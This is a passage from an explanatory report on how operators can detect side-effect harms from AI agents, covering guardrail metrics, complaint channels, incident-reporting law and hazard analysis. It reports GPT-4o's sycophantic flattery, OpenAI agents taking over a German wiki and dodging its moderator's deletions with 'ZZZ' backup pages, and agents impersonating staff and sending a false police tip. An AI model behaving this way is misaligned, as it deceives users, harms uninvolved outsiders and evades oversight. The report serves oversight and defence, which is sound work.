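A comparison can find harm only in outcomes that someone measures. A guardrail metric is one that a team watches for harm while trying to improve another. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example in which Spotify tests a change meant to increase music listening and also tracks podcast listening, in case one grows at the expense of the other. The support company could aim to resolve more tickets while using returned invoices and edits without a matching request as guardrails.

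Guardrails can be useful inside a large organisation even when nobody outside it is at risk. According to InfoQ (2021), Airbnb built its system to stop teams from launching changes that improve their own metrics but damage another team's. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* says the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect a decline. Spotify sells its experimentation software, so it has an interest in promoting guardrails, but the figure suggests that changes often damage something their designers were not trying to affect.

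A test on 50 tickets would find no significant rise in almost any rare harm, so finding none is not enough to pass a guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore use a non-inferiority test, in which the team decides how much worsening it would tolerate and the change passes only if the data rule out anything worse. Suppose the support company already has one harmful event per 10,000 tickets and would tolerate at most one more. The test would then need about 124,000 tickets per group to give an agent that adds no harm an 80% chance of passing at a one-sided 5% significance level.

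Each added guardrail makes a harmless agent less likely to pass them all. With five independent guardrails at 80% power each, it would pass all of them only 33% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that teams need to compensate by raising the power of each test, which requires more cases. Teams that don't will block many good changes and may learn to ignore the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

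OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows that a comparison test can miss a harm even when it affects the people in the test. GPT-4o was a chat model in ChatGPT, not an agent, so the case concerns harmful replies rather than unauthorised actions. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company knew before the release. Its tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions.

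The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test measured the wrong outcomes, so adding more users would not have helped. OpenAI judged the models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had also added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards that trained the update. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on a test of approval. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The equivalent mistake with an agent would be to train it to close tickets and then judge it by how many it closes.

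OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. This lets people who use a model closely raise a harm that has no metric yet, but it depends on their judgment being more reliable than the test results they overrule.

### Harms for which nobody chose an outcome

An operator that responds to the GPT-4o case by measuring everything will get more false alarms. If it compares 100 unrelated outcomes at 5% significance, it should expect about five false alarms even if the agent is harmless. The standard Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by 100, but detecting a rise from 1 to 2 harmful events per 10,000 cases would then take about 560,000 cases per group instead of 235,000.

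A more practical approach is to search many outcomes in one set of cases, pick out the suspicious differences and test only those on new cases. The company might notice in January that customers in the agent's group have more unverified cards, and then use February's tickets to check whether the difference is real.

Broad outcomes are also useful because nobody has to name the harm in advance. The support company could count every database change that no request explains, including a wrong address, an unverified card or a change to a setting that nobody had thought to protect. But the count would also include harmless changes, which can hide a small rise in a serious harm.

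People can also read a few dozen cases from each group, without knowing which group each case came from, and describe anything that seems odd. This can't detect one bad edit in 4,000 tickets, but it might reveal behavior that appears in every run, such as the 40 requests to the address-checking service.

Some harms will become apparent only after the experiment ends. If the company has kept a holdout and stored both groups' records, it can compare the groups on an outcome it had not considered at the time. Without those records, it would have to start a new experiment, and perhaps take the agent away from some customers.

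Choosing a good outcome to compare doesn't help if the operator can't observe it in either group. Even a perfectly randomised trial would have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police if it had measured only changes in Anthropic's own systems.

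## Complaints and reports from users and outsiders

The people an agent affects can report harm that the operator never chose to measure, whereas rules, guardrail metrics and database checks all depend on the operator deciding what to look at. Reid, for example, can notice that an invoice hasn't come without knowing that the support company uses an agent.

People find many faults that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, not automated monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Those people were not necessarily customers, and the study could not count incidents that nobody detected. Reports from people also took more work to handle. Many of the AI incidents had to move between teams, and they took longer to mitigate than incidents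 in other services.

### From harm to a usable report

A complaint helps the operator only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an agent and finds somewhere to report it. Someone at the company must then read the report and match it to a run. The shares in this table are invented, and each applies to the cases that passed the previous step.

| Step | Complaints alone | With a log search for every complaint |
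|---|---|---|
| Notices the harm | 50% | 50% |
| Connects it to an agent | 20% | Not needed |
| Finds a channel | 50% | 50% |
| Someone reads the report | 80% | 80% |
| Someone matches it to a run | 50% | 90% |
| All steps | 2% | 18% |

With five damaged records a month, the company would get one usable report every ten months from complaints alone. The last column shows the result if software lists, for every complaint about an account, the agent runs that changed that account. Reid then doesn't have to suspect an agent, and the company gets about one usable report a month. Adding this list takes little extra work if the company already logs which records its agents change.

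In real cases, this process has failed at each step. Two organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing until the company contacted them. The moderator of a German wiki noticed edits by OpenAI's agents but took them for spam. Five days after Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). In March 2026 Anthropic received complaints about its coding agent but could not at first tell them from ordinary variation in feedback. In August 2025 it received a surge of complaints but did not see which change to its systems had caused them.

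### Users who gave the agent its task

Users are the easiest group to hear from. They know they are using an AI product, they can often report a problem from inside it, and the operator can attach the session to the report.

Users can notice problems before an operator does, as they did with Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025, although these lowered the quality of Claude's replies rather than causing side effects on other people. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault far more common,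 and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to compare them with recent changes to its systems. The first fixes came on 2 September, four weeks after the first fault began.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics had not captured the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and gets much the same final score. Users may have been able to notice it more easily because the routing fault was "sticky". Someone whose request went to the wrong server would probably have their follow-up messages sent there too and get several poor replies in a row, while the average over all requests barely changed.

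The complaints were still hard to use. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. An operator can keep such controls and ask anyone who complains for permission to read only the session they complained about. It can also keep a dated list of changes to its models, prompts and servers, and check it whenever complaints rise.

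In a similar case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April 2026. One contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for over an hour, the software discarded the agent's earlier reasoning at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug.

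Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A company that sends quality and billing complaints to different teams could easily miss such a connection. Anthropic says the fixes were possible because users sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

Users are much less likely to report harm to someone else than harm to themselves. Reed, for example, got the right address and a polite confirmation, and so has no reason to complain.

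### Other people inside the organisation

Employees can search the company's records and know what a normal account looks like, so one who opens Reid's account might notice that two unrelated customers share an address. But the employee may assume that a colleague made a typing error and fix it without telling anyone. The correction helps Reid, but the company still doesn't know about the other four damaged records. A button marked "I fixed something odd" would preserve the evidence with little effort by sending the account number and the old value to whoever runs the agent.

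Employees who suspect something more serious need a way to report it that doesn't depend on their manager. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Only four explicitly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle, though the companies may do more than they publish. Anthropic's framework describes three channels for employees, one of them anonymous.

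A report can also stall after it arrives. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites four people familiar with the matter who said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from others, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

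### Outsiders with no account or contact

Every step of the chain is hardest for outsiders. The German site, DseWiki, is a wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board in May 2026 and made more than 15,000 edits. The messages were about technical questions typical of the tasks labs use to train and test models, so this was probably not a customer deployment.

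The moderator first noticed spam on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026), and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. When the agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". At one point they were creating about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. In Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*, the site's owner compares the experience to an old-fashioned troll attack. The people affected noticed the harm and spent tens of hours repairing it, but they were wrong about its cause.

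Outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They recognised the speed and subject matter as typical of AI agents. About half of the user names suggested a link to OpenAI. Public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the edits. Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The public learned of the case on 4 September, three months after the moderator first noticed something wrong.

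In other cases the recipient had to work out that an agent was involved. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a press inquiry sent under the name Michael Chen to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin found it slightly odd and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston at another organisation, who ran it through an AI detection tool. Few recipients would do this, and such tools make mistakes.

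Wikipedia requires approval for automated editing, which made its editors' job easier. In March they blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running without approval. But according to the agent's blog, which Gizmodo quotes, the block came weeks after its first edits. The editors also had to question the agent to find out whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia.

### Making an agent's actions traceable

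An operator can give outsiders three things: a statement that an agent took the action and who runs it, a public address for complaints, and a reference number. An email from the support agent could end like this:

> An automated agent run by [company] sent this message. To report a problem, write to [address] and quote 7f3a91. You do not need an account.

If a complaint includes the reference number, the company can find the run without any other details. The same text could go in the comment on a wiki edit or the free-text box of a web form. For page requests, it could go in the field that names the visiting software, where search engines' crawlers often put a contact link. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had included such a line, anyone who opened it could have traced it that day, though the site's spam filter might still have kept people from seeing it.

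The software that carries out the action should add the line, because an agent may omit it or write something false. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October 2026 in which agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The user names on DseWiki also show why a name alone isn't enough. Some contained "OpenAI", but anybody can type that, and a moderator had no way to check it. An operator that answers enquiries about reference numbers can confirm which actions were its own and deny the forgeries.

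When an agent can't include a message with an action, people can still trace the action to the operator if it sends all its agents' traffic from internet addresses registered in its own name. Public registries list an abuse contact for each block of addresses. A complaint based on DseWiki's server logs would probably have gone to Microsoft first.

None of this reaches Reid, who received nothing from the agent. The company's database could instead notify the account holder of any change of address, using the contact details from before the change. Many banks do this to catch fraud. Reid would then learn of the edit within minutes rather than when an invoice failed to arrive.

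Outsiders also need somewhere to send complaints if the agent gave no contact address. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed 11 developers and found that six explicitly described reporting channels, several of them mainly for users or security researchers.

### How much goes unreported

Drug regulators have collected this kind of evidence since the 1960s, through "spontaneous reports" from doctors, and later patients, who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with the number of reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions, the figure was 85%.

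In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration. More serious problems were less likely to reach the agency, so the operator of an AI agent can't assume that the worst harms will produce complaints.

These percentages don't transfer directly to AI agents, but there are reasons to expect the reporting of side effects to be worse. A doctor has medical training and knows which drugs the patient took and where to send a report. Reid has none of these advantages and may ask for another copy of the invoice instead of reporting the problem.

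Under-reporting rates varied too much across the studies to give an operator a reliable multiplier for estimating total cases from reports. If 94% of cases go unreported, each report stands for about 17 cases. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so ten reports could stand for anything from 56 cases to 500. An operator needs a separate check to find the right multiplier. It could take a random sample of accounts, look for damage in the database, and count how many of the affected customers had complained.

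### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators can still learn something from reports without knowing how many people took a drug. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how large a share of complaints mention a particular problem in two groups:

PRR = (share of complaints about the agent that mention the problem) / (share of other complaints that mention it)

Suppose an online shop gets 400 complaints about orders that an agent handled, and 24 of them (6%) mention a wrong address. It gets 4,000 complaints about other orders, and 60 of them (1.5%) mention a wrong address. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, which is 4. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 6.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

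Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, counted a drug-reaction pair as a signal if it had at least three reports, its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was at least 2 and a standard test suggested the association was more than chance. These criteria produced 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain. About 70% were already known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses and 17% needed further investigation. An operator should likewise treat a high PRR as a reason to examine runs, not as a finding of harm.

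The ratio gives no rate of harm because it divides by complaints, not by orders. The same complaints fit very different situations:

| | Agent-handled orders | Other orders |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints that mention a wrong address | 24 of 400 | 60 of 4,000 |
| If the shop had this many orders | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Address complaints per 10,000 orders | 24 | 6 |
| If it had this many instead | 50,000 | 100,000 |
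| Address complaints per 10,000 orders | 4.8 | 6 |

In the second situation, the agent does slightly better than employees on addresses, even though the PRR is still 4. Its customers rarely complain about anything else, perhaps because they never wait on the phone, so address problems make up a larger share of a smaller total. Even the figures per 10,000 orders count complaints, not mistakes, so they would mislead the shop if customers were more likely to report one group's mistakes than the other's.

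Many unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If the agent goes down for a day and 800 customers complain about the outage, 24 of 1,200 complaints will mention a wrong address. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) falls to 1.3, although the agent has damaged just as many records. Publicity can exaggerate a signal, because customers who see a news story about an AI mistake may look for that mistake and report it more often.

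Side effects also make complaints harder to sort. Reid had no order or ticket that the agent handled, so the shop in this example would put a complaint like Reid's in the comparison group. Suppose 20 of the 60 wrong-address complaints in that group came from an agent's stray edits. Moving them to the agent's group would give 44 wrong-address complaints out of 420 there, against 40 out of 3,980 in the comparison group, and the PRR would rise from 4 to about 10. The shop should therefore sort complaints by whether an agent changed the customer's record, not by who handled the order.

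### Biased ratings and floods of reports

Ratings are more common than complaints, but they give less information about what went wrong, and the people who leave them are not typical. In Alibaba's experiment with customer service agents, customers rated only 17% of chats. Suppose 2% of the support company's 20,000 monthly customers are unhappy, and that 30% of unhappy customers leave a rating but only 5% of happy ones do. The company would get 120 bad ratings and 980 good ones, so 11% of ratings would be bad even though only 2% of customers were unhappy.

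The bias matters less for comparisons over time, as long as the same kinds of people keep responding. But if the agent decides when to ask for a rating, a new version could raise its average by not asking annoyed customers, so the company's own software should send the request after every ticket or a random sample of them. Ratings also reward whatever pleases users, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

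Easy reporting channels attract poor reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Volunteers had to read the rest carefully, because a convincing false report takes longer to dismiss than an obvious one.

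An operator that accepts only detailed reports could miss a damaged record whose only sign is a vague complaint such as "my invoice never came." Software can search the log for the account, date or reference number in each report and move reports that match an agent's action to the front of the queue. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that formal incident report forms ask only for what people can reasonably provide and let them mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The operator can also send a few test complaints a month from an address with no account to check whether a real one would get through and how long it would take.

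Duplicates also make counts of reports unreliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news stories. It has at least three entries about the agents on DseWiki, with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives the starting date as May 2023, three years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the takeover in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face. A count of entries would include the wiki incident at least three times. Sidhu and colleagues propose giving the first report of each incident an ID that later reports can cite.

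### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outside researchers can report a flaw before it harms anyone. Software companies have accepted such reports for decades, and many pay for them through bug bounties. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending the practice to general-purpose AI. It calls for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass reports to every company the flaw affects. The last proposal matters because operators often share the same few models, so a flaw in one company's agent may be present in hundreds of others.

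Existing bounties suit repeatable faults better than rare side effects. OpenAI has a safety bounty that covers harmful actions by its agents, but the behaviour has to occur in at least half of attempts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. An agent that overwrites a stranger's record once in 4,000 runs would fall far below that threshold. Researchers must also use their own test accounts as the victims, which protects the public but means the programme isn't designed for someone like Reid, who has one damaged record and doesn't know how to reproduce the fault.

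### Legal duties to report serious incidents

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that lead to a death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other incidents.

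It is unclear when the duty in Article 73 starts. The listed date was 2 August 2026. The amending law of July 2026 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the duty seems to apply already. However, the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026, notes that the final version had not appeared.

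The draft has gaps that matter for side effects. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises it for assuming that one system causes one failure on one occasion, which leaves out harm that builds up across many small events or several agents. Sidhu and colleagues add that the Commission's reporting template covers mainly harm to users, while the OECD's framework covers a broader range of affected people and organisations.

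Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", a duty that already applies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

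OpenAI filed a report about DseWiki, but the Commission would not say when. The Next Web points out that the takeover caused no measurable harm and so had no obvious deadline. The moderator's lost evenings don't fit any of the categories. The duty to report also applies only to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

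OpenAI has voluntarily gone some way beyond these duties. Its September 2026 *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers "unexpected or concerning model behavior", whether or not damage has been proven. A report still depends on the company noticing the behaviour, and outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office, brought the wiki case to light.

California requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of these incidents, which New York has also adopted, mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, but it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

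None of these AI laws would require the support company to report the edit made to Reid's account. If Reid lived in the EU, data protection law might require a report, because sending his invoice to Reed's address could disclose his personal data to a stranger.

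## Choosing a set of signals

The law leaves most decisions about monitoring to the operator, and no operator has the resources to apply every method to every run. An operator can list what the agent can change and who could be hurt, find an observable trace of each harm, and then compare the signals that could reveal that trace.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to process suppliers' invoices. The agent matches each invoice to an order, updates the supplier's record in the accounting system, and emails the supplier if something is missing. The system then pays the invoice into the bank account in the record. Warehouse and payroll staff also depend on this system. The company and all its figures are invented.

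### Listing what could go wrong

The list should start from the agent's permissions, because its job description is usually narrower. This agent's job is to process invoices, but its credentials let it edit any supplier's bank details, email any address and send the accounting system unlimited queries. For each permission, the company should ask who would be hurt if the agent used it wrongly.

A hazard analysis is a structured way to answer that question. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail, why, and with what result. Pan and colleagues adapt it to AI in a table that links each kind of failure to its typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. For the invoice agent, one row might list picking the wrong supplier as the failure, two similar names as the cause, and a mismatch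 between the supplier numbers on the invoice and the edited record as the signal.

FMEA is less suited to harms that occur when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of ferries set off the devices, and the cars could not drive off at the other end. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A presentation from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, calls such cases "unsafe but not unreliable". An agent that completes its task but damages someone else's record belongs in the same category.

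System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for these harms by studying how parts of a system control one another. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives four steps, which the manufacturer could apply like this:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a supplier going unpaid.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The accounts manager instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the accounting system, and the system returns success codes.
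3. For each command, list the ways it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Step 3 uses a fixed set of prompts, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to advanced AI systems:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A supplier changes banks, and the agent leaves the old account in place |
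| The agent gives it, and it causes harm | The agent writes one supplier's bank details into another's record |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent changes an account after the payment file has gone to the bank |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent repeats a search for hours and slows the system for everyone |

Step 4 often reveals that information is missing. For example, when the agent edits the wrong supplier's record, it gets a success code and neither supplier is notified, so nobody can notice the mistake until a payment is misdirected.

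Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so a team might reasonably try both STPA and an older method such as FMEA on one agent before choosing. FMEA is easier to start with if the team already has a list of components.

### Turning each harm into a trace

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents by starting from people, including those who never use the agent. It lists what each person values, turns each value into a possible loss, and identifies what the agent could do to cause that loss. In its example, a user of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent emails colleagues about moving the meeting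 and tells them about the treatment.

Doshi and colleagues then write requirements that software can check. For example, after each change to an event, the agent must send every attendee exactly one email. They tested the approach on a formal model of the system, not on a working agent. They recommend it for agents with narrow jobs, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. Invoice processing is a narrow enough job for this approach.

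| Harm | Who bears it | Observable trace | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten bank details | The supplier who goes unpaid, and the manufacturer | The account holder's name does not match the supplier's | Accounting system's change log and the bank's records |
| Message to the wrong company | The supplier whose prices leak | The recipient is not the company on the attached invoice | Outgoing email |
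| Overload of the accounting system | Warehouse and payroll staff | One run sends far more queries than usual | Accounting system's load records |

If the team can't identify a trace that a harm would leave, it should create one or withdraw the permission that makes the harm possible. When bank details are changed, for example, it could send a notice to the old contact address, which would have warned Reid.

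The monitoring needs the same scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis. The hazards it found include a model call that the tool never logs and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. An operator whose monitor is a model should check for similar gaps.

### Putting a value on a signal

Signals that detect the same number of incidents can differ greatly in how much harm they prevent. In a lecture on outbreak detection, Leskovec (2017) judges sensors for contaminated water by how quickly they detect a contamination, how many contaminations they detect, and how many people drink the water first. For an operator, the number of people affected is usually closest to what matters. A simple formula combines it with cost:

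value of a signal = *H* × *d* × *s* − *c*

*H* is the harm expected in a year if nobody notices, *d* is the chance that the signal leads someone to recognise a harmful case, and *s* is the share of the harm they can still prevent at that point. The yearly cost *c* covers running the signal and handling its false alarms.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) estimates *H* by multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance that it turns into harm and by the average severity of that harm. Suppose the invoice agent writes bank details to the wrong record 30 times a year, one in five of those errors leads to a misdirected payment, and the average misdirected payment is $20,000. Then *H* is 30 × 0.2 × $20,000, or $120,000 a year. The calculation assumes that harm only follows a failure, so "failure" has to include side effects of runs that completed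 their task, or those side effects would count as zero.

The share *s* depends on detection delay. Srivastava and Sah use the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. If the losses built up evenly, a signal that stopped trading after five minutes would have prevented 89% of them. A signal that took an hour would have prevented none, even with perfect recall.

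The table lists the value of six signals for the invoice agent. In addition to the $120,000 for bank details, the assumed yearly harm is $60,000 from messages to the wrong company and $50,000 from overload.

| Signal | Harm | Chance of detection | Share still preventable | Yearly cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly comparison with the bank's list of account names | Bank details | 90% | 90% | $12,000 | $85,200 |
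| Clerk's approval before each change | Bank details | 70% | 100% | $30,000 | $54,000 |
| Alert on queries per run | Overload | 90% | 80% | $4,000 | $32,000 |
| Recipient check before sending | Messages | 60% | 100% | $9,000 | $27,000 |
| Suppliers' complaints about missing payments | Bank details | 95% | 20% | $3,000 | $19,800 |
| Model's nightly review of sent messages | Messages | 80% | 10% | $10,000 | −$5,200 |

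Complaints have the highest recall in the table, because almost every unpaid supplier eventually gets in touch. But by then the company can recover only a fifth of the money. The nightly review of messages detects more errors than the recipient check does, but costs more than it saves, because the wrong company has usually read the message by morning.

The nightly comparison comes first only because the company can still stop or recall most payments the next day. If the company switched to instant payments, which leave within minutes and cannot be recalled, the preventable share would fall from 90% to 5% for the nightly comparison and from 20% to zero for complaints.

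| Signal | Value with recallable payments | Value with instant payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly comparison | $85,200 (1st) | −$6,600 (6th) |
| Clerk's approval | $54,000 (2nd) | $54,000 (1st) |
| Alert on queries | $32,000 (3rd) | $32,000 (2nd) |
| Recipient check | $27,000 (4th) | $27,000 (3rd) |
| Complaints | $19,800 (5th) | −$3,000 (4th) |
| Nightly message review | −$5,200 (6th) | −$5,200 (5th) |

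The best signal becomes the worst, although its recall and cost have not changed. For irreversible harms, signals are worth little unless they arrive before the action takes effect. The company may also be able to make the harm reversible again by holding the first payment to any changed account for a day. The nightly comparison would then be as useful as before, and paying a few suppliers a day late probably costs less than having a clerk approve every change.

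### Working with uncertain figures

Few operators know these inputs well, and public incident counts can't supply a base rate. The sources behind *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, contain too little information about reversibility and financial loss. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that we rarely know how many people interact with a given system, and it estimates harm as a range.

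An operator can work around this by calculating how large the harm must be for a signal to pay for itself, which is *c* / (*d* × *s*). For the nightly comparison with recallable payments, that is $12,000 / 0.81, or about $15,000 a year. The signal would still be worth having if the company's estimate of $120,000 were eight times too high, so the company doesn't need to settle whether the true figure is $80,000 or $150,000.

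An average also understates rare disasters. If the agent could redirect a whole $10 million payment run once in 20 years, that risk adds $500,000 a year to *H*, but 19 years in 20 would pass without any evidence of it. An operator should value signals for such an event separately and ask whether it could survive the loss.

The company also has to count harm to others. If a price list leaks, the manufacturer may only have to apologize, while the supplier may lose a contract. If the company counts only its own losses, the recipient check could look like a waste of money.

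### Combining signals

The values in the table cannot be added together when two signals cover the same harm. With recallable payments, the nightly comparison alone prevents $97,200 of harm a year. If the clerk and the comparison miss cases independently, the two together prevent about $113,200. The clerk therefore prevents only about $16,000 of additional harm but costs $30,000, so the company would do better without the clerk's approval step.

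Two signals may tend to miss the same cases. If one check catches 70% of cases, another catches 90%, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.1). But if similar company names cause errors in both, they could miss up to 10% together. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in this way without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two monitors that use the same model and read the same log may therefore be little better than one. A second signal is more useful if it draws on different data, such as the bank's records, or comes from people the agent does not deal with.

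For six signals, a spreadsheet can compare all 64 combinations. If payments can be recalled, the best combination is the nightly comparison, the alert on queries and the recipient check, worth $144,200. Adding complaints would lower that total by $720, because they would then help only in the few cases the nightly comparison misses. The company should keep the complaints channel anyway, because the formula counts only harms already on the list and complaints can reveal others.

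When there are many more candidates, such as hundreds of places to put a check, the operator can add signals one at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most benefit. *Tools for large graph mining* (Leskovec and Faloutsos, 2008) cites a theorem that this method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible benefit for the same number of signals. The theorem holds if each signal adds less benefit the more signals the operator already has. This condition fails when one signal depends on another, such as an alert that is useless without the log that explains it.

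The theorem also doesn't account for cost. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that choosing by benefit alone can give a selection arbitrarily worse than the best one, and so can choosing by benefit per dollar. Suppose the budget is $10,000. Choosing by benefit alone could spend it all on one signal that prevents $50,000 of harm, when the same money would have bought ten signals that each prevent $40,000. Choosing by benefit per dollar could start with a $100 signal that prevents $1,000 of harm, which leaves too little for a $10,000 signal that would have prevented $80,000. The paper's remedy is to select signals both ways, and an operator can then keep the better result.

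### Matching methods to kinds of harm

An operator with no figures can still rule out methods that don't suit the harm. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence for each method, and they assume a good action log. "Sudden" harm does most of its damage within hours, while "gradual" harm builds up over many runs.

| Method | Rare | Common | Inside the operator's systems | Outside them | Sudden | Gradual |
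|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching logs after another company's incident | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Reading a random sample of logs | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Model review of every run | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good if live | Poor |
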